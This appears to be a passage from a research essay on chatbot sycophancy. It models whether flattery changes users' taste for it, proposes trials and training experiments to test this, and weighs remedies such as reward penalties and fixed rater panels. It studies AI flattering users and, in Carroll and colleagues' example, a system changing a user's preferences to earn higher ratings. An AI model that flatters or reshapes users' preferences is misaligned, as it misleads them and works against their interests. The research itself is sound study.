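Both explanations predict that people like sycophantic models and that such models are popular, so surveys and popularity figures showing this can't separate the two. In the worked example, the bounded loop ends with people wanting 2 units of flattery and the model supplying 3. If people had always wanted 2 units, the same training would also give them 3, without any loop. A survey taken after the loop ends would find the same users and models in either case.

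The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot, is a snapshot of this kind. So is Naveed and Fain's finding that people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default. Trends in the models alone, such as the nearly flat one in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, are also ambiguous, because developers may be suppressing flattery.

Researchers need to test whether people's taste for flattery changes when the flattery they receive changes. No published study appears to have compared the two explanations this way for chatbots. Five study designs could do so, and some existing experiments come close.

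### Measuring taste and flattery on one scale

The condition for runaway, b(k − 1) > c, compares how much flattery people want with how much they get, so a study must measure both in the same units. Ratings of how much someone likes a chatbot don't provide a shared unit.

A study using a bank of graded responses would separate the two explanations. For each prompt, researchers write several responses with the same facts, advice and length, but with increasing amounts of agreement or praise. A participant sees two unlabelled responses from neighbouring levels and picks the one she prefers. Her taste, p, is the level at which she stops preferring the more agreeable response. The bank needs separate sets for warranted and unwarranted agreement, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement depends on whether the claim is valid.

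Kirk and colleagues have already built a similar task for warmth. In a preliminary study, 297 participants talked to four versions of a chatbot at once, each with a different level of warmth, and ranked them by preference. In the month-long trial, however, each person rated only the version they had been using. If they had also done the ranking task at the start and end of the month, the trial would have measured whether exposure changed how much warmth they wanted.

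### Months with an agreeing or a candid model

In an exposure trial, researchers randomly assign people to an agreeing or a candid model for several months and give everyone the blind test at regular intervals. Let D be the difference between the two groups' average tastes, and F the difference between the two models' flattery. Subtracting one group's taste equation from the other's gives

> dD = b × F − (b + c) × D

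The baseline, p₀, cancels out, so the study doesn't need to measure it. D starts at zero and at first grows at the rate b × F, so early tests give an estimate of the exposure effect, b. D eventually levels off at F × b / (b + c), so a long enough trial also gives c.

Exploitation predicts that D stays at zero. Bounded coevolution and runaway both predict that the agreeing group comes to want more agreement, while resistance predicts that it comes to want less.

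The main confound is that an agreeing model usually differs from a candid one in other ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire that can check for this by scoring uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately. People who used a chatbot designed to be highly sycophantic rated it far higher on uncritical agreement than people who used a less sycophantic one (d = 2.17), but they also rated it as more excited (d = 0.46). A change in users' taste after months with such a chatbot could therefore come from its enthusiasm rather than its agreement. Studies that vary warmth have the reverse problem, because sycophancy can change with it. The model used by Kirk and colleagues scored 36.9% on a sycophancy benchmark at the coldest setting tested and 88.6% at the warmest.

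Participants can also undo their assignment by asking the chatbot to be blunter. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models given their style through written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models steered through their internal activity shifted by less than 0.25. A trial lasting months would probably need to steer the model's internal activity.

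The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues had random assignment and weeks of exposure, but neither ended with a blind comparison.

### The same pairs for new raters each year

An archive study shows the same few hundred pairs of responses to a new sample of raters every year. Since the responses don't change, a lasting change in what people choose has to come from the raters or their circumstances. The study measures how p changes in the general public. Combined with a record of how flattering popular chatbots were each year, it also gives a rough estimate of how strongly people's taste follows the chatbots' flattery.

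The closest existing work is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Overall, voters judged both responses bad in 17.1% of these votes. For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters gave this verdict more often over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

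Voters who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January, even though the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. An archive study should therefore ask raters to choose between responses rather than score them one at a time. If raters scored flattering responses lower each year, they could appear to be growing resistant to flattery when they had only become harder to please.

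The archive should also include control pairs that differ in something other than agreement, such as clarity. Chen and colleagues similarly estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's own drift. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

Their result doesn't show that the taste for agreement stayed the same, because the stronger model in a pair is the one that wins more votes overall, and that model may not be the more agreeable one. Analysts could use the same votes to help test this by finding pairs in which one model is clearly more sycophantic and checking whether its share of wins rose. The public log contains no prompts or responses, so they would have to measure sycophancy separately. They could do this for many of the models, since 73 have openly published weights.

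The biggest confound in an archive study is that other things also change between years. Public attitudes may shift for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and old responses may seem dated. For example, raters in 2030 might reject a flattering response from 2026 because it sounds old, even if they enjoy flattery in the current style.

### Before and after people start using chatbots

The simplest comparison is between people who use chatbots a lot and people who hardly use them, but the two groups differ in ways that may have led one to use chatbots more. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, only the people who chose to confide in a chatbot expected it to be less judgmental than a human stranger. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or emotional support from AI.

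An adoption study tests the same people before and after they start using chatbots, along with people who don't start. Suppose future heavy users pick the agreeing response 63% of the time before adoption and 66% afterwards, while non-users go from 55% to 56%. The gap at the end is 10 points, but 8 of those points were there at the start, so adoption accounts for at most 2.

This design estimates the exposure effect in everyday life, and the tests before adoption give the most direct estimate of the baseline, p₀. Under exploitation, people should not change when they adopt a model. Under runaway, later adopters should change more than earlier ones did, because the models they use are more flattering.

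When people start using a chatbot is still a confound. Someone may start confiding in one because her marriage has ended, and the divorce could also make her want more agreement. A university or employer could avoid this by giving people access in a random order, but people who don't already use a chatbot are getting harder to find. In the month-long study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 47.2% of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

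### Two lines of models

In a training experiment, a developer trains two lines of successors from one model. In the live line, each new version learns from the ratings of that line's own users. In the fixed line, each version learns from the ratings of a panel who use neither line and whose taste the researchers check every round. Both lines use the same prompts, number of comparisons and strength of optimisation. Roff's cricket experiment had a similar design, with mate choice in some lines and random mating in others.

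The fixed line gives an estimate of the overshoot, k, which is the ratio of the model's flattery after training settles to the panel's taste. The live line then shows the additional flattery from changes in users' tastes. With the numbers from the worked example, the fixed line stays at 1.5. The table shows how much flattery the live line gains every 5 units of time.

| Exposure effect (b) | First period | Second | Third | Fourth |
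|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (bounded) | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 (runaway) | 1.23 | 1.77 | 2.32 | 3.04 |

After one period, the live line is ahead in both cases. Whether the gains are shrinking or growing becomes clear only in later periods, so the experiment has to run for many rounds.

Both groups should rate the same mix of their own and other people's conversations. If the live raters judge their own conversations and the panel judges other people's, the live line could become more sycophantic simply because people prefer responses that agree with them, without any change in taste.

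Adding raters can't make up for having only two lines, because the lines may drift apart by chance. Wei and colleagues ran a loop of this kind with simulated users and small image models. Even then, the computing required limited their main experiments to one run per setting, although three repeat runs of one setting gave consistent results.

### Taking the flattering model away

A withdrawal study follows people after they lose access to an agreeing model. If they then use no chatbot, only the pull back to the baseline, p₀, still acts on their taste. The distance between their taste and p₀ halves every 0.69 / c units of time. We can therefore estimate c from the speed of the return and p₀ from the level at which taste settles.

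If researchers replace the flattering model with a candid one, the candid model also affects people's taste. Taste then moves towards a different level at the rate b + c, so researchers who ignored this effect would overestimate c if b were positive.

A slow return would be worrying even if the exposure effect were small. If taste never returned, c would be zero, and any positive exposure effect combined with any overshoot would cause a runaway.

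Kirk and colleagues came close to this design for warmth. They followed up their single-conversation trial after a month without AI and found no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship. But they hadn't asked about this right after the conversation, so the effect may have faded or may never have existed. In the four-week trial, they asked on the last day of exposure, not after a break.

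People who lose one chatbot can easily switch to another, which would hide a return to the baseline. The loss may also affect their answers, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest. The first test should probably come after any annoyance or sadness has passed, although a long wait makes a fast return harder to measure.

### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that developers let flattery follow users' tastes in the archive and adoption studies.

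| Study | Main estimate | Exploitation | Bounded coevolution | Runaway | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure trial | b | No difference between groups | Agreeing group wants more agreement | Agreeing group wants more agreement | Agreeing group wants less |
| Archive study | Change in p over the years | Choices stay the same | Agreement wins more often, then levels off | Agreement wins ever more often, up to a ceiling | Agreement wins less often |
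| Adoption study | b and p₀ | No change on adoption | Taste rises, by a similar amount each year once models settle | Taste rises, by more for later adopters | Taste falls |
| Training experiment | k | Lines stay together | Live line pulls ahead, then the gap settles | Gap keeps widening | Live line falls behind |
| Withdrawal study | c and p₀ | Taste was never altered | Taste falls back | Taste falls back if c is above zero | Taste recovers |

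The models in the exposure trial and the withdrawal study don't change in response to users, so neither study alone can distinguish bounded coevolution from runaway. To distinguish them, researchers must either let the models keep changing or combine estimates of b, c and k.

### Placing one product

Suppose researchers study a chatbot. In the exposure trial, the agreeing model supplies one more unit of flattery than the candid one, and the difference in taste levels off at 0.4, so b / (b + c) is 0.4. In the withdrawal study, the difference halves every 4.6 months, so c is about 0.15 a month and b is therefore about 0.10. In the training experiment, a panel with a taste of 1 produces a model with 1.8 units of flattery, so k is 1.8.

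The push towards runaway is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, less than the pull back of 0.15, so this product is in the bounded regime. If its developer kept retraining it on its own users' ratings, and their baseline taste were 1, taste would settle at about 2.1 and flattery at about 3.9. Under exploitation, flattery would stay at 1.8, so even a bounded loop would more than double it. If only half of the ratings came from exposed users, flattery would settle at 2.25.

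A runaway would require an overshoot above 2.5. But this conclusion depends on how precise the estimates are. If the plausible range for b were 0.05 to 0.20, the push would be between 0.04 and 0.16, so it could be above or below 0.15. The researchers would have good evidence that exposure changes taste, but they couldn't rule out a runaway.

### How many people would it take?

The exposure effects measured so far are around d = 0.2, although they are effects on related preferences, not on the taste for agreement itself. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is

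> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.2, each group needs about 393 people, or about 526 for a 90% chance. If the true effect is half as large, these numbers quadruple.

Dropout increases the required sample sizes further. At the 15.7% rate in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 466 people per group to end up with 393. If dropout were as high as in the study with OpenAI, they would have to recruit over 1,000.

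Kirk and colleagues lost fewer people. They allowed one missed session a week and paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 91.2% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end of the month. At that wage, six months of ten-minute sessions every weekday would cost about £260 per person before bonuses, or roughly £240,000 for 932 people.

Testing everyone before the trial and adjusting for that score would cut the required sample roughly in half if scores at the start and end had a correlation of 0.7. The two tests have to measure the same thing, which the first and later surveys by Ibrahim and colleagues did not.

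### Ethics and access

An exposure trial might cause the harm it is meant to measure. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. If flattery had a similar effect, a group of 466 would include about 20 such people, and a trial lasting several months could affect more. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, weekly educational material and a detailed debriefing at the end. A longer trial should have at least similar safeguards, as well as rules for stopping early.

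A safer option is to compare an ordinary chatbot with a more candid one, so that nobody gets more flattery than usual. But this makes the difference between the groups smaller. On one benchmark used by Naveed and Fain, the default model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, the accuracy-first version 54.8% and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. The difference in agreement between the default and accuracy-first versions is about half the difference between the two extremes. If the effect on taste is proportional to this difference, the safer trial needs about four times as many people.

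Outside researchers could run every design without a developer's help except the training experiment, which would require live ratings and permission to retrain a popular model twice. OpenAI gave the researchers in the month-long study access to conversation data, but that is much less than control over training. An independent group could instead train an open model on volunteers' ratings, but the volunteers may be unusually interested in AI, and many would keep using commercial chatbots during the experiment.

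## How does the answer change the remedy?

If people's taste for agreement doesn't change, a developer can estimate how much it distorts the ratings and correct for that. If chatbots do change that taste, a correction that is large enough now may be too small next year, and the developer also has to weaken the feedback loop between users and training. Weakening the loop takes more work, because the developer has to control who rates the model and what data it learns from in every round of training.

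### Correcting a fixed bias

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The aim is that preference training should not make the model agree with such beliefs more often than the base model did. Many possible models would meet this condition, including the base model itself, but keeping that one would discard everything else the training had taught. They choose the model whose response probabilities are closest to those of the ordinary trained model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They prove that only one model fits this description, and that ordinary training produces it if the reward includes this penalty:

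> penalty = log(m₁ / m₀) / β, or zero if that is negative

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀, and the penalty exactly cancels that factor.

In the earlier example, raters chose agreement 60% of the time and every agreeing response scored 0.405 more than every correcting one, so the penalty is 0.405. At β = 5, a base model that agreed with a false belief 30% of the time would end up at 76% without the penalty and stay at 30% with it.

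The change is the smallest possible because the penalty treats all agreeing responses to a prompt alike. If raters' preferences made a kind correction three times as likely as an equally accurate but curt one, it stays three times as likely with the penalty. Optimising less would also reduce sycophancy but would lose some of that kindness.

The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the example with one charming response among a hundred agreeing ones, no penalty is needed at β = 0.1, but a penalty of about 0.61 is needed at β = 1. A developer who calibrates the penalty during a light test run could therefore set it too low for the full run.

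The method has other drawbacks. The developer must detect both that the user's belief is false and that the response agrees with it. If the detector classifies a true belief as false, training penalises the model for correctly agreeing. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make errors, and that a model optimised against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by implying agreement instead of stating it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes a lot of computation, so they suggest a single penalty that holds average agreement steady. Agreement could then rise on some prompts as long as it fell on others.

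The penalty also does not affect the base model's sycophancy. This is a serious limit, because Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models arose before preference training.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to score how sycophantic a response was from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted this score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 pieces of feedback on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike. Choosing from more responses made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward, but less under the penalised one. They tested the penalty on 300 poems by selecting responses, not by training a model, and left the trade-off with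 overall performance to later work. They also caution that probes can be brittle.

Developers have used related methods on commercial models, such as the sycophancy score that OpenAI used in training GPT-5. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that new models trained on artificial relationship scenarios were less sycophantic in every area of personal guidance, not just relationships. Anthropic notes that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because many things change between models. For the same reason, it's unclear how much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o came from the sycophancy score.

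### Reweighting the comparisons

A developer can also correct the preference data before training a reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, how open the user seems to disagreement and what the claim is about. The developer can then give some groups more weight, so that training doesn't reward agreement when the user needs a correction.

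Suppose 80% of comparisons involve valid claims, and raters pick the agreeing response in 65% of those. The other 20% involve false claims, and raters pick the agreeing response in 40% of those, so they pick it 60% of the time overall. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of claim would learn a bonus for agreement and apply it to false claims too. If the developer gave both kinds equal weight, the overall figure would fall to 52.5%. At β = 5, the model that started at 30% agreement would end up at about 41% instead of 76%.

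This works only if raters prefer correction when the user is wrong. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred correction of invalid moral claims, so giving those comparisons more weight should help. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred agreement with such claims, so the same step would make the model more sycophantic. The developer would have to drop those comparisons or ask other people to rate them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the data but didn't train models on a reweighted version, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

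If the exploitation explanation is right, either correction should keep working. The developer would need to revisit it if they optimised harder or people started asking different questions, but not because people had come to like agreement more.

### Why a fixed correction can fail

Suppose the developer keeps the penalty at 0.405 while a few years of chatbot use raise raters' preference for agreement from 60% to 70%. The reward gap grows to 0.847, so the penalty offsets less than half of it. At β = 5, the model that started at 30% agreement ends up at 80%, higher than it would have reached with no penalty under the raters' original preference.

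The worked example shows a related problem if the exposure effect is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same (a baseline taste of 1, an overshoot of 1.5 and a pull back of 0.2). Without a remedy, these values produce a runaway. Suppose the developer subtracts a constant 0.5 units of flattery from whatever training would produce. If people's taste is exactly 1, the model supplies 1 unit and nothing changes. But if their taste has reached 1.1, the model supplies 1.15 units, which pushes taste up further, and the excess then doubles about every 24 units of time. The subtraction lowers the amount of flattery at any given level of taste, but it doesn't change how much flattery increases when taste rises.

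A penalty recalculated in every round does better. If it always holds the model to the same rate of agreement, a growing taste for flattery can't produce more of it, which breaks the loop. This works only if the detector stays accurate as the growing penalty increases the incentive to evade detection.

### Raters whose taste stays put

The developer can also break the loop by taking ratings from a fixed panel of people, regularly testing their taste for agreement and keeping it at the baseline. Users' tastes can still change, but those changes don't affect the next model.

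In the worked example, such a panel stops the runaway. Training still targets a taste of 1 but overshoots to 1.5 units of flattery, which is more than users wanted at the start. Their taste still rises towards that level as they use the model, and settles at about 1.36.

The table shows what happens if some of the ratings come from users instead.

| Share of ratings from users | Users' taste settles at | Flattery settles at |
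|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 75% | 2.82 | 3.55 |
| 90% | 11 | 15 |
| 100% | never | never |

A small number of panel ratings is enough to prevent a runaway here, but flattery can still settle at ten times its original level. Preventing a runaway is therefore too low a standard for choosing the panel's size.

If training removed the overshoot and supplied exactly as much flattery as people wanted (k = 1), flattery and the taste for it would both return to 1, even with users as the only raters. The return would be slow because each slows the other's fall, and the remaining distance halves only about every 5.5 units of time. With a panel and no overshoot, flattery drops to 1 promptly, and the remaining distance for taste halves about every unit of time. A developer whose users have already developed a stronger taste for flattery would therefore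 do best to use both remedies.

Even then, the model flatters people as much as they wanted before chatbots. Someone who has always liked hearing that her symptoms are nothing to worry about would hear it from the model, and may delay seeing a doctor. A panel protects against changes in the bias, but correcting the original bias still requires a penalty or better data.

A panel's values can also become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system tied to people's past preferences matches society less well as it changes, and can slow that change by anchoring its users to older values. A panel chosen in 2026 and never replaced could still be deciding in 2036 what counts as a polite or fair answer. The developer could reduce this problem by regularly recruiting new members and testing only their taste for agreement, with the same response pairs each time.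 But if everyone's taste for agreement had grown, the developer would have to search for unusual people, whose other opinions might also be unusual.

### Mixing in reference data

A developer can keep part of the training data fixed instead of correcting the raters. Wei and colleagues show that their simulated loop reaches one stable outcome with enough of this reference data, and they offer a method for choosing it efficiently.

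The developer first decides which features the model's output must keep and sets a minimum level for each. Each kind of reference example has a cost, and the aim is to find the cheapest mixture that keeps every feature above its minimum in the long run. Calculating the long-run outcome for every mixture would be very slow, so the method assumes the worst case, in which the examples users pick contribute as little as possible of each feature. Finding the best mixture for a given share of user-picked data is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The method repeats this for many shares and keeps the cheapest solution.

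For sycophancy, the protected feature might be correcting false beliefs. Suppose the developer wants the model to correct at least 60% of them, and users' picks make up a quarter of the training data. Under the method's assumption that none of those picks contain a correction, 0.6 / 0.75 = 80% of the reference examples must contain one. If users' picks make up 40% of the data, every reference example must contain a correction, and above 40% the method can't guarantee the target.

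Wei and colleagues tested the method on their image model, with simulated users who initially liked only aeroplanes. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output, and set the cost of those pictures at 25 to 30 times that of pictures of aeroplanes or cars.

| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Protected kinds after 20 rounds |
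|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of all ten kinds | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Even mix of all ten kinds | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Mix chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The chosen mix met the target for about a third less than the even mix that also met it. However, it used far more user-picked data than the stability theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this experimental result.

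No one seems to have applied this method to sycophancy, where it would be harder to use. A classifier can easily recognise a frog, but recognising a warranted correction requires knowledge of the facts. Requiring a minimum number of corrections also doesn't ensure that the model corrects the right people. And the reference data has to be free of flattery, because if a preference-trained model writes it, users' tastes can get back into the training data.

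### Less live feedback and less exposure

When users' tastes change, ratings from live users bring that change directly into training, so a developer worried about a feedback loop between users' tastes and the model's behavior should limit the weight of those ratings. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a reason to limit it under either explanation.

Developers can use feedback from users to find problems without letting users' approval decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a developer can use it to find bad responses without rewarding whatever gets a thumbs-up. Anthropic does something similar when it tests new models on conversations, shared by users through its feedback button, in which earlier models were sycophantic. But a developer who discounts users' approval can also miss real complaints, such as that the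 model has become preachy or cold.

A developer can also reduce the flattery that reaches users. Because user profiles can increase inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems should summarise profiles differently or leave them out when a question calls for a factual correction. If sycophancy is sensory exploitation, this improves only the current model's answers. If flattery also changes users' tastes, it should reduce how much flattery they want from the next model.

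A single company has limited control over how much flattery its users encounter, though. If they spend most of their time with a competitor's more flattering chatbot, their taste for flattery could grow anyway, and the company could lose them as customers by offering a candid model.

### Should users choose the style?

Many developers would rather let users choose the model's style. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If users' bias is fixed, offering a choice of styles can be harmless. A user can get warm encouragement while drafting a poem without her taste changing, then switch to a blunter style when she needs to check a contract.

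But letting people choose a style doesn't protect them from the bias they already have. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their three-way choice experiment that style options alone are unlikely to be enough. The experiment measured one choice after short conversations, so it doesn't show what people would choose after experiencing the consequences. Still, the people who most need correction may be the least likely to choose a candid style. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models already agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement, versus 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

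If people's tastes shift toward the style they use, choosing a style can reinforce the preference behind the choice. Suppose an app offers a candid style with 0.5 units of flattery and an agreeable one with 2.5, and people pick whichever is closer to their taste. Ana's baseline taste is 1.4 and Ben's is 1.6, so Ana picks the candid style and Ben the agreeable one. With an exposure effect of 0.5 and a pull back toward baseline of 0.2, Ana's taste falls to about 0.76 and Ben's rises to about 2.24, so each would like the other's chatbot much less than before. If the developer also retrains each style on the ratings of the people who chose it, the agreeable style can run away toward more flattery even when the average across all users looks stable.

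There are good reasons to respect the choice anyway. Adults choose their friends and newspapers partly for agreement, and few people would want a company to overrule them. Choice also lets people ask for more candour than the default provides. The worked example gives another reason to prefer choice to ratings. Ben's taste rises because the app offers him only a style more flattering than he wanted. If people could set flattery to exactly the level they wanted, there would be no overshoot, and their taste would drift back to the baseline.

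A reasonable compromise is to let users choose a chatbot's tone but not its verdict. Someone could ask for praise, jokes or bluntness, and the chatbot would still say that their contract has a bad clause. This would be simplest for factual questions, because in personal advice the tone is often part of the message.

### Whose preferences should training serve?

Suppose a writer wants blunt criticism of her short stories, but after a year with a flattering chatbot, she prefers praise and is happy with it. If the chatbot caused that change, training the next one on "what she prefers" could mean training it to criticize, as she first wanted, or to praise, as she wants now. Under the sensory exploitation explanation, this problem doesn't arise, because the model can only appeal to tastes she already has.

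*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible targets for an AI system that can influence people's preferences. It finds that each can either reward influence that people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be of much use.

One option is to use her preferences from before the change. Then the model gains nothing directly by making her easier to please. But this could hold her to views she has good reasons to abandon. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns. Retraining it later might not help, because by then he may ask for that encouragement. It is also hard to tell which preferences came before the change when people have used chatbots for years.

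Another option is to use her preferences afterwards, since people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF comes close to this, because raters judge a response after reading it. But a model can then get better ratings by changing the rater's preferences. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates the idea. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes the sum of these ratings does best by converting him. Waiting longer before asking for his opinion wouldn't solve this. A long delay can reveal hidden harms, such as the distrust that clickbait eventually causes, but it also gives attempts to influence him more time to work.

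A third option is to ask what she would want on reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses guided conversations with a language model to help people work out their values before an AI system learns from them. Such a conversation might remind the writer that she wants to get published. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and ignore others, depending on what caused them. A change that came from careful thought deserves more weight than one that came from overlooking information.

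People still reflect using their current tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would allow only systems whose effects people endorse when judging by their final preferences. A writer who had come to love praise might endorse the chatbot that taught her to love it. If that chatbot also guided her reflection, it would be hard to rule out its influence on her answer.

Using the taste she would have had without any chatbot, which is the baseline in the worked example, would guard against harmful changes but also rule out improvements. If the model supplied no flattery, taste in the example would fall from 1 to about 0.29, well below the baseline. Some people would call that learning to take criticism, while others would say a company had trained its customers to expect less kindness. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister or welcome,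 depending on the story attached to it. A developer whose product changes tastes therefore has to judge which changes are good.

The most cautious of their eight targets allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. In some of their examples, this means doing nothing. This target may be less restrictive for sycophancy, because a person's earlier and later selves often share a goal. The writer's two selves disagree about praise, but both presumably want to know that a magazine will reject a story because of its ending. Training could serve that shared goal first and let her current self choose the tone, on which they disagree.

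### Measures that help under either explanation

Developers can act before they know which explanation is right. They can start with the pre-training and fine-tuning data, as Yang and colleagues recommend, because the flattery a model learns from that data doesn't depend on raters' preferences. If people's tastes can change, removing this flattery also gets them used to less of it.

Developers can grade responses against facts and written standards where these exist. They can also test whether the model agrees with users who are wrong and whether it challenges users who are right. Without the second test, a strong penalty for sycophancy could produce a contrarian model that still scores well.

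The developer should recalculate any penalty whenever it trains a new reward model. If tastes are fixed, recalculating takes little effort and the penalty should stay about the same. If tastes are rising, the penalty will rise with them. A higher penalty wouldn't prove that tastes had changed, since a new mix of prompts or raters could have the same effect. To check, the developer could run an archive study. This would cost far less than having a panel rate all the training data, and would help the developer decide whether to pay for such a panel.
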